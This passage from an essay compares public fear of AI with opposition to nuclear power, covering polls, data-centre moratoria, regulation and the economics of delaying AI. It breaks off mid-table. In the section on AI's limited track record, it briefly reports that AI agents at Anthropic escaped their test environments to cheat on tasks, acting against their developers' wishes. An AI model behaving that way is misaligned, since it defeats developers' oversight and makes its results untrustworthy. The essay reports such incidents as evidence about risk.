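Others think the fear is justified but distrust the people spreading it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition between AI companies is dangerous. But Karpf also notes that Anthropic was leading that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Downes doubts that Amodei's proposals would address the danger he describes.

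A company that is ahead could gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind, so Karpf's suspicion is reasonable. It applies less easily to Coxon, who gave up his job.

### Does using AI make people less afraid?

More than a billion people now use AI, while few people have ever seen the inside of a nuclear reactor. *AGI imagined* predicts that familiarity and good experiences will make AI seem less risky, as long as the feared harms do not occur.

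So far, greater familiarity with AI has not made Americans less afraid of it. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who told Gallup they knew at least something about AI rose from 64% to 70%. Over the past year, the share who thought it did more harm than good also rose, from 31% to 39%. Rutgers found that half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users. In the older YouGov poll, frequent users were much more worried about extinction than people who never used it. This may be because frequent users read more about AI, rather than because using it frightens them.

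Nuclear power became less of an unknown risk over the decades without becoming any less dreaded, and the same could happen with AI.

Everyday use could still weaken support for a ban. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a coal plant, so households noticed no difference when utilities cancelled reactors. People who rely on a chatbot would notice immediately if it disappeared. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports that usefulness shapes people's opinions of AI more than fear of harm does. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

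### The experts are worried too

In the 1970s and 1980s, people could compare their fear of reactors with expert opinion. Some scientists warned about radiation and emergency cooling, but professional risk assessors ranked nuclear power as far less risky than the public did. With AI, there is no obvious gap like this between experts and the public, because the experts disagree.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Ignorance of safety research may make experts overconfident, but researchers who are already worried may also be more likely to study it.

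Surveys of specialists have a similar problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, warns that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually concerned about AI, and that its experts are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Hubinger's 10% is likewise a personal judgement rather than a measured rate.

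Experts also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress and people who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. It argues that each group treats the future as more settled than it is, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider.

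Expert warnings can change what people believe, at least for a short time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about the risk of extinction from AI. Their average estimate of that risk rose by 6 percentage points, although 54 did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. People who attend such events are not typical of the public, but the result suggests that such estimates are easy to change.

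### A risk with almost no track record

The world's reactors have run for long enough, and had enough serious accidents, for researchers to estimate how often to expect another.

AI has no comparable track record. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and the four years since have passed without a catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or about 10% per decade, which is Hubinger's estimate. If Hubinger is right and the risk is spread evenly over the decade, the world had about a 96% chance of getting through those four years safely. Getting through them should therefore shift that person's view only from 50–50 to about 51–49 in favor of zero risk. Even this small shift assumes that old models are a good guide to new ones, and small reactors were a poor guide to the larger ones that outgrew their containment buildings.

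Records of smaller failures would help, as they do for reactors. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up an office to study similar reports from reactors only after Three Mile Island.

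Some of the incidents happened at Anthropic, where agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. Cases like these show that AI agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes, but not how often such a failure would become a catastrophe. Estimates of that still depend on the judgement of specialists, who disagree.

### Is the fear out of proportion?

Fear of extinction from AI looks excessive if judged by how many people the technology has already killed, because no AI catastrophe has happened. But even if the risk were 1% a year, four years would very likely pass without one.

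Expert opinion is not much more help, because nobody has shown which experts are right. The 27% of voters who think extinction is likely are certainly more pessimistic than Sharp, and probably more pessimistic than Hubinger, since "likely" usually means a chance of more than half.

One could also weigh the fear against the size of the possible harm. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths, so even a very small risk would justify serious concern. But this argument needs some evidence for the probability, or it would justify equal alarm about any imaginable disaster. The incidents METR documented are a reason not to assume the probability is negligible, but they do not show that it is as high as 10%.

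There is not enough evidence to call fear of an AI catastrophe disproportionate. Scientists could tell that fear of radiation from Three Mile Island was disproportionate because they could estimate the dose and compare it with natural radiation. Judging by their priorities, most Americans are not very afraid of AI, since only 6% of voters rank it among their top two issues.

Specific claims and demands are easier to judge. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans support even if it slows development, could be worthwhile at a much lower level of risk than would justify halting development. Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet includes a date, so people will be able to check by September 2027 whether AI has become as dangerous as he feared.

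## Where fear could slow AI, and where it could not

Opponents of a reactor could fight it at permit hearings, in federal court, before a river commission, or through a state that refused to help plan an evacuation. Almost all the similar opportunities to block AI apply to data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. To build one, a company needs a site, tolerant neighbours, and permits for land, water and power, but an American company can release a new model without anyone's permission.

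### What opponents have stopped

Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 American data-centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* by Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks these disputes. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

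The newest count, for July to September, covers only cancellations, not delays. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company, attributed 16 cancellations to community opposition, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at about $64 billion. The two groups count different things, so the drop from 45 to 16 does not mean that opposition has weakened.

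Many places have also temporarily stopped considering new data centre projects. There are more than 300 local moratoria (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). Local governments passed 173 in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July, on the largest kind of data centre. Of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by early November, 46 went in favour of tighter control (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Some moratoria now face lawsuits (Heatmap, *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim*, 2026).

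People's reasons for opposing data centers are mostly practical. Greenwood lists electricity and water use, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure, and a draft law in Memphis adds traffic, vibration and wastewater. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that ranchers in Texas worried about their water supplies. The timing also suggests that fear of extinction did not start the backlash, because the June moratoria came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and about three months before the September alarm.

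Fear of AI could still be adding to the opposition. A council can defend rejecting a building over noise but would struggle to defend rejecting one because AI might take people's jobs, so opponents have good reason to talk about noise. Similarly, in the Calvert Cliffs case, people who may have feared radiation sued under a general environmental law.

Some local governments pause data centres before anyone has proposed one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a moratorium in Superior, Wisconsin, that followed a Google proposal in a neighbouring town, and another, lasting through 2031, in an Arkansas county. Boise, Idaho, passed one in November with no applications pending. A city gives up little at first by passing a moratorium like Boise's, which may not stop any projects.

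This helps explain why so many moratoria have had so little effect on construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found that only three were likely to be delayed (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Those three projects accounted for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria, and the firm expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027. Most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until the pause was over (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). Data Center Watch's totals are much larger, probably in part because residents can also stop a single project without a moratorium.

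State governments could do more. Of the 34 winning governors in Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), 12 support a ban or moratorium. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts, or 41%, of planned capacity, which implies a national total of about 390 gigawatts. That is more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028, so developers would probably never have built much of it even without the pauses. Thomas also points out that the new governors promised pauses while they write new rules, rather than bans.

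It is hard to tell how much voters cared about AI and data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but ABC News reports that data-centre regulation was not a top issue for most voters. People may agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, but not list it among their own top issues.

### Texas changes the rules

The closest parallel to the nuclear licensing stoppages happened in Texas, the largest American market for data centres. In late 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, facing rural opposition and an election, he ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections and paused approvals to power up large new ones. On 21 September he stopped their environmental permits too, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa,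 2026). Developers had begun building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for the grid, but those plants need air permits, so the second order blocked that option as well.

The permit freeze was incomplete and lasted about eight weeks, compared with about 18 months for the licensing stoppage after Calvert Cliffs. Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* that two campaign groups had identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order. Regulators then suspended 17 construction approvals and demanded paper applications. Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and permitting resumed within two weeks. One of the first permits went to a gas plant for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

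Texas may follow with a second freeze. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. The regular session ends on 31 May and new laws would generally take effect on 1 September, so the pause could last about four to seven months unless she reaches a deal sooner. Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to supply nearly 30% of the capacity the country adds in 2028, or about 18 gigawatts. Construction has not started on most of the projects due that year.

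Barkin and colleagues worry much less about governors who only want to set conditions. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade or redesign its cooling system and carry on, much as utilities added cooling towers in the 1960s. During a freeze, a project that still lacks a permit can only wait, which is expensive for a large project. In New Mexico, Oracle has moved to protect itself from the cost of delays to the $165 billion Project Jupiter. Davis and Olson attribute the delays to local opposition, permitting and power supply.

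### Who could block a model?

No American regulator licenses frontier models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test most leading companies' models before release.

In the spring of 2026, after new models proved very good at finding flaws in software, some officials in the Trump administration proposed regulating AI "like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute called the officials' change of mind a "textbook overcorrection" in the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He did not estimate what stricter rules would cost or how many attacks they might prevent, so he showed that officials had changed their minds quickly, but not that they had become too cautious. The White House eventually asked companies to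 share models voluntarily.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. According to a November article in Reason magazine, Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump has promised not to hinder the industry, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber. Even for data centres, only 16% of the winning congressional candidates whom Data Center Watch tracked support a ban or moratorium.

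A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would make it difficult to block a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. Under the draft, a model would stay on the market during a dispute, whereas a finished reactor stayed closed for each month that people argued over it. Opponents of a model would therefore achieve much less than opponents of a reactor did with equally good evidence.

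States have begun to pass their own AI laws. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require approval before release. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure never became law. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, although the company said it would rewrite that part.

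The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends a single, clear set of federal rules, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Central rules would give opponents fewer places to intervene, but a stoppage would then affect the whole country, as one did in 1971. By contrast, when Texas froze its permits, developers could still build in most other states. The article also praises the nuclear model without mentioning the AEC's conflicting duties. And having one federal regulator did not stop New York from keeping Shoreham closed.

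The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, which sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and stricter rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect, the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

### Software, users and rivals

An AI company can train a model elsewhere and sell it over the internet to people in a town that has banned data centres, whereas a utility cannot move its reactor out of a state that turns against it. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A government could ban the release of new open-weight models, but it has no practical way to recall every copy of those already released.

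AI also has a larger constituency than nuclear power had. More than a billion people use it, and developers have signed $1 trillion in leases to support the current expansion, so many landlords and lenders would lose money if it stopped. Yet these users have done little to protect data centres. In March, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed building one in their area. They may see no contradiction between using AI and opposing a local data centre, because a chatbot works just as well from one in another state.

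Governments also fear falling behind their rivals. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this fear produces too little regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule. He thinks this belief depends on three assumptions, and he rejects them all:

- **A lead will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
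- **Rules slow companies down.** He thinks well-designed rules often help them, because they reduce uncertainty.
- **Racing ahead makes a country safer.** He expects the same dangerous abilities to spread to its adversaries, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Two governments could both end up worse off by dropping safeguards, even if each has reason to do so. Suppose that dropping them gives a country an advantage worth 3 but creates dangers that harm each country by 2. Whatever the other does, a country is better off by 1 if it drops its safeguards. But if both drop them, each gains 3 and loses 4, a net loss of 1.

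Abiri's evidence also weakens the case for one country stopping alone. If leads disappear within months, a country that halts will soon lose its lead, and a rival may build the dangerous system anyway. The 2% gap may understate the American lead, since two systems can score similarly on an easy test but differ much more on difficult work. His argument that rules help companies draws on research that is mostly about environmental regulation. Unlike a halt on AI development, regulations such as exhaust standards let car makers keep designing cars.

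Cold War rivalry did not prevent the decline of the American reactor industry. The pursuit of prestige helped start the industry in 1954, but by the 1970s utilities could stop ordering reactors without weakening the country's nuclear arsenal. Civilian and military uses are more closely linked in AI, because the same model can help a business and an army. A government that halted commercial AI development would probably also set back its own military, so it has a stronger reason to resist public pressure for a halt.

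### The few places where a government could stop AI

A government would find it much easier to stop new models from being trained than to remove old ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Only a few companies develop frontier models.

The largest data centres are also few and easy to find. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction that should together provide more than 24 gigawatts in 2027, nearly half of what SemiAnalysis expects the whole world to add that year. The sites average about 600 megawatts each, more than half the output of a large reactor, which makes them hard to hide.

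The concentration of chip production supports Heninger's view that a halt is feasible. A government that controlled the supply of chips would not have to win a zoning dispute in every county. But it would need the cooperation of the few countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines, which earn a great deal from selling them. Companies could also keep using the chips they already have, unless governments closed working data centres as Germany closed working reactors. Protesters have so far focused on data centres near their homes, where they can vote and take part in permit hearings, but their town councils have no power over chip production in Taiwan.

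### Which nuclear mechanisms could recur?

| What slowed reactors | Closest match in AI | Could it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Local and state vetoes | Zoning, grid, water and air permits for data centres | Already happening, with a small effect on construction so far |
| Rules that changed during construction | Permit freezes such as the one in Texas | Yes, though data centres take less time to build |
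| Backfits to finished plants | New safety requirements for models already released | Often cheap for models on a company's own computers, impossible to enforce on every published copy |
| A licence to operate | Approval before a model's release | Only with a new law |
| Customers who had to cover overruns | No close match | Unlikely, because most AI customers can switch or stop paying |

Rule changes during construction are the biggest danger, because they can waste money a developer has already spent. But data centres are exposed to this risk for less time than nuclear reactors, because they are built faster. In November 2026, about three quarters of the capacity due in the leading states in 2027 was under construction, while most of the capacity due in 2028 had not been started. That suggests data centres take roughly one or two years to build, whereas the Beaver Valley reactors took six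 and thirteen years to go from construction permit to operating licence. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a state changes its rules in a way that affects unfinished projects. A two-year project would have a 36% chance of being affected, compared with 89% for a ten-year project.

Delays can also hurt shorter projects. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a developer who has bought them but cannot switch them on pays interest and loses part of their useful life. But a reactor that opened a year late could still run for decades.

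A nuclear backfit can mean tearing out finished pipes, but a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can often add a filter or a monitoring system for every user at once. Requiring the company to retrain the model from the beginning would cost far more, and would most resemble the nuclear experience if the rules changed again before the new training was complete.

Utilities had little reason to resist expensive requirements while captive customers paid for them. AI companies compete for customers and bear much more of the risk themselves, so they have more reason to fight costly rules in Congress and in court. They also have more to lose if demand falls short. If investors lose confidence in AI while governors are freezing permits, it will be as hard to tell which caused a cancellation as it was with reactors.

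## What an overcorrection on AI would cost

A long halt in AI would delay people's access to applications that already work, slow economic growth, and delay or prevent some discoveries. Trials give good estimates of what people would lose by waiting for the applications. Forecasts of the lost growth differ by a factor of about fifty. The loss from late or missed discoveries could be the largest of the three, but estimates of it are mostly guesswork.

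### A year's delay in breast screening

Breast screening is one of the best-tested applications of AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to have their mammograms read by two radiologists or to have an AI system decide whether each scan needed one radiologist or two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, at the same rate of false alarms.

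A review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the rates behind those percentages. For a million women screened, they work out as follows:

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6,400 | 5,000 | 1,400 more |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 1,550 | 1,760 | 210 fewer |

If a country that screens a million women a year adopted the system a year late, it would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening that year. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women that suggests a figure closer to 1,000. Radiologists would also have more reading to do that year, because AI cut the amount of reading in the Swedish trial by 44%.

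The difference of 210 in the second row was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from about 620 fewer cancers to 320 more. Finding 1,400 cancers earlier would save fewer than 1,400 lives, because most of them would probably have turned up at a later screening or never caused symptoms. Treating a cancer that would never have caused symptoms does the patient no good, but finding it still raises the percentage of cancers "caught". An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra detections are a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the trial did not measure deaths. The year's delay would lead to 70 deaths if early detection saved one in 20 of these women, or 14 if it saved one in 100.

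Many restrictions on AI would not cause this loss. A ban on training new frontier models would not affect the Swedish system, because it reads images and hospitals were using it before ChatGPT existed. But a rule that made hospitals seek new approval for every AI tool would affect it.

Some delay is also worth having. The results on cancers found between screenings came out three years after the last women joined the trial, and they are the main evidence that the system does not miss dangerous tumours. Two other tools have done worse, and delaying either would have done patients little harm. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis that hospitals were already using when an independent test showed it was only modestly better than chance. In another trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, but doctors with access to it scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it.

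### Slower growth

Suppose AI gradually raises a country's output over ten years and then stops adding to it. If everything happens a year late, output is slightly lower in each of those years and then catches up. The total loss equals one year of the finished gain (ignoring interest and other growth). In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, the forecasts imply very different losses:

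| Forecast | Gain after ten years | Total cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.66% | $0.2 trillion |
| Low end of an optimistic range | about 6% | $1.8 trillion |
| High end of that range | about 36% | $10.8 trillion |

The sceptical figure comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, and is an upper limit on productivity gains from AI. The optimistic range comes from a 2023 forecast by Michael Chui and colleagues that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth until 2040. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses this range in its model. Both forecasts are older than the current generation of AI models. Some economists consider growth of 10% a year possible, in which case a delay would cost more than any figure in the table.

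These figures assume that everything stops for a year. Most rules do much less, and the closest thing to a measured cost comes from the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the rate of new ones. They estimated that the value users got from apps would fall by about a third in the long run. They did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained, so the study does not show that the law was an overcorrection. It does suggest that much of the cost of a rule comes from products that are never released.

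### Discoveries that come late

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly of disease and old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure nearly all disease and reverse ageing. If AI led to treatments that prevented even 1% of deaths, delaying those treatments by a year would result in about 620,000 more deaths.

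Nobody can test that 1% figure. Estimates of what America lost by building so few reactors are uncertain too, but researchers knew what a reactor does and how much coal pollutes. Heninger's view that society would manage without advanced AI is equally hard to check, since people may never notice the lack of a drug nobody invented.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The costs of delay matter only in comparison with the harm that delay might prevent. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

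In his first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people run it, but each year it has a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). People should keep running the AI until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in America at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person a year, so v is about 6.

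With 10% growth and a 1% risk, another year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so people should continue. With a 2% risk, the cost rises to 12%, which is more than the gain, so they should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, and no one can say which is closer to the truth.

How long people should carry on depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life, v, then rises slowly, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk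 of extinction.

The difference arises because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the average American today has a wellbeing of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so they have little reason to risk their life for more wealth.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single one, taken when people switch the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

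| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than greater wealth, because the ceiling on the benefit from wealth does not apply to extra years of life. So anyone who thinks AI will mainly make people richer should be cautious, while someone who expects it to cure diseases can reasonably accept much more risk. Caring more about the distant future strengthens both positions. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but it can exceed 90% if AI also halves the death rate.

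The model includes only two options, using AI or not using it, though Jones acknowledges that in practice people could wait until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the paper by adding the option of a pause. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases.

### How much is safety worth?

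Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). This time he assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income a country should spend on making it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person.

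The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is again measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for the rest of an average American's life. With what Jones regards as low values for effectiveness (0.01) and risk (1%), the answer is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of national income.

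His main calculation assumes that spending is more effective. It starts with a 1% risk over ten years, which spending could at most halve, and assumes that spending a whole year's income would cut the risk by a quarter. The country should then spend 15.8% of its income every year for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

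For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's income during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Slowing AI would also mean giving up income to reduce a risk, so the same reasoning could justify an expensive slowdown. But the result depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, and Jones has no measurement of that. If a country spent 8% of its income on rules that made AI no safer, that would be an overcorrection even if the danger were real.

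### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a cautious conclusion without assuming that extra consumption matters less as people get richer. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may prove disastrous, and a sector that has switched may not be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots after learning that they harm students. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

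If both technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain, where N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. On the right, μ is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that such a disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss if all this happens, including the damage d (as a multiple of the sector's output) and all future losses, discounted at a rate ρ.

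Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a new technology is disastrous, with the disaster arriving after 20 years on average if it is. They also assume that half of the sectors that have switched to the technology cannot go back, and that the damage is one to five times those sectors' output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8%, but only about 3% of sectors should have switched if the technology grows at 2.6% a year. All of them should have switched after about 40 years.

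If the technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. This result depends on the damage being severe. Where the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The recommended delay also depends on the 4% discount rate. The formula multiplies future damage by 1/(ρ − g_N), which is about 71 when growth is 2.6% and 500 when it is 3.8%. A small change in either rate could therefore greatly alter the recommended delay.

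Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, which favours waiting. If people learn mainly by using it, as hospitals did in the Swedish trial, a ban on early use would leave them almost as ignorant as before. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. In their model, a company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon.

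### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom became known partly for warning about human extinction, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. In it, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation has three steps:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left.
2. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so the average person would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
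3. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, average remaining life becomes (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% limit comes from valuing a year of life in the 34th century as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future by 3% a year, and applying that rate to the same choice lowers the limit to about 44%. At that rate, a gamble with a 50% risk is worse than staying put, even though it looks overwhelmingly good without discounting.

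Waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching. Let p be the risk today, and let safety research reduce it at a rate r. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative answer. With Bostrom's death rates and no discounting, it gives these delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
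|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In this model, if safety is improving slowly, it is better to launch at once, even at a 50% risk, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement. In more complex versions, it is better to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can test the real system. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

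The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. To give people an average of 40 more years to live, it assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are young enough to live through a short wait. When the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, lowering the death rate in the formula to 1% lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost nine years.

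A more basic objection is that Bostrom counts only people already alive, though extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Anyone who gives those generations much weight will want to wait far longer, as Bostrom argued in earlier work. He says he has left this question for another paper.

The calculation also ignores how years of life are distributed. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected fraction of people killed, rather than the chance that everyone dies. Suppose 100 people have 40 years left each, or 4,000 in total. Killing 97 of them so that the other three could live 1,400 years each would raise the total to 4,200. This is an improvement if only total years count, but almost anyone would call it murder. One could reply that each of the 100 might prefer the gamble if nobody knew who would survive, but that defence requires their consent, which the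 formula does not take into account.

Consent is central to *Full speed ahead!*, the reply by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people have the preferences the model assumes. If people were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects most would reject the question as absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. Nor does he accept leaving future people out now and considering them later, since politicians might act on the paper in the meantime.

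Häggström is right that a life-expectancy calculation cannot authorise a company to risk everyone's life. His standard also has a downside, because people who are dying now have not agreed to wait. Delaying AI is still different from imposing that risk, since the people who delay it did not cause the cancer that kills a patient in the meantime.

### When is a delay worth it?

A rough break-even rule brings these arguments together. A delay is worthwhile if

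fall in the probability of catastrophe > (years of delay × yearly benefit) ÷ loss from catastrophe.

At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would cost $3,400 trillion. The first three rows below use that figure and the growth forecasts given earlier. The last row counts lives worldwide and assumes that AI would otherwise prevent every death.

| What a year's delay would cost | Fall in risk needed to justify it | Longest delay worth accepting to cut a 1% risk to 0.5% |
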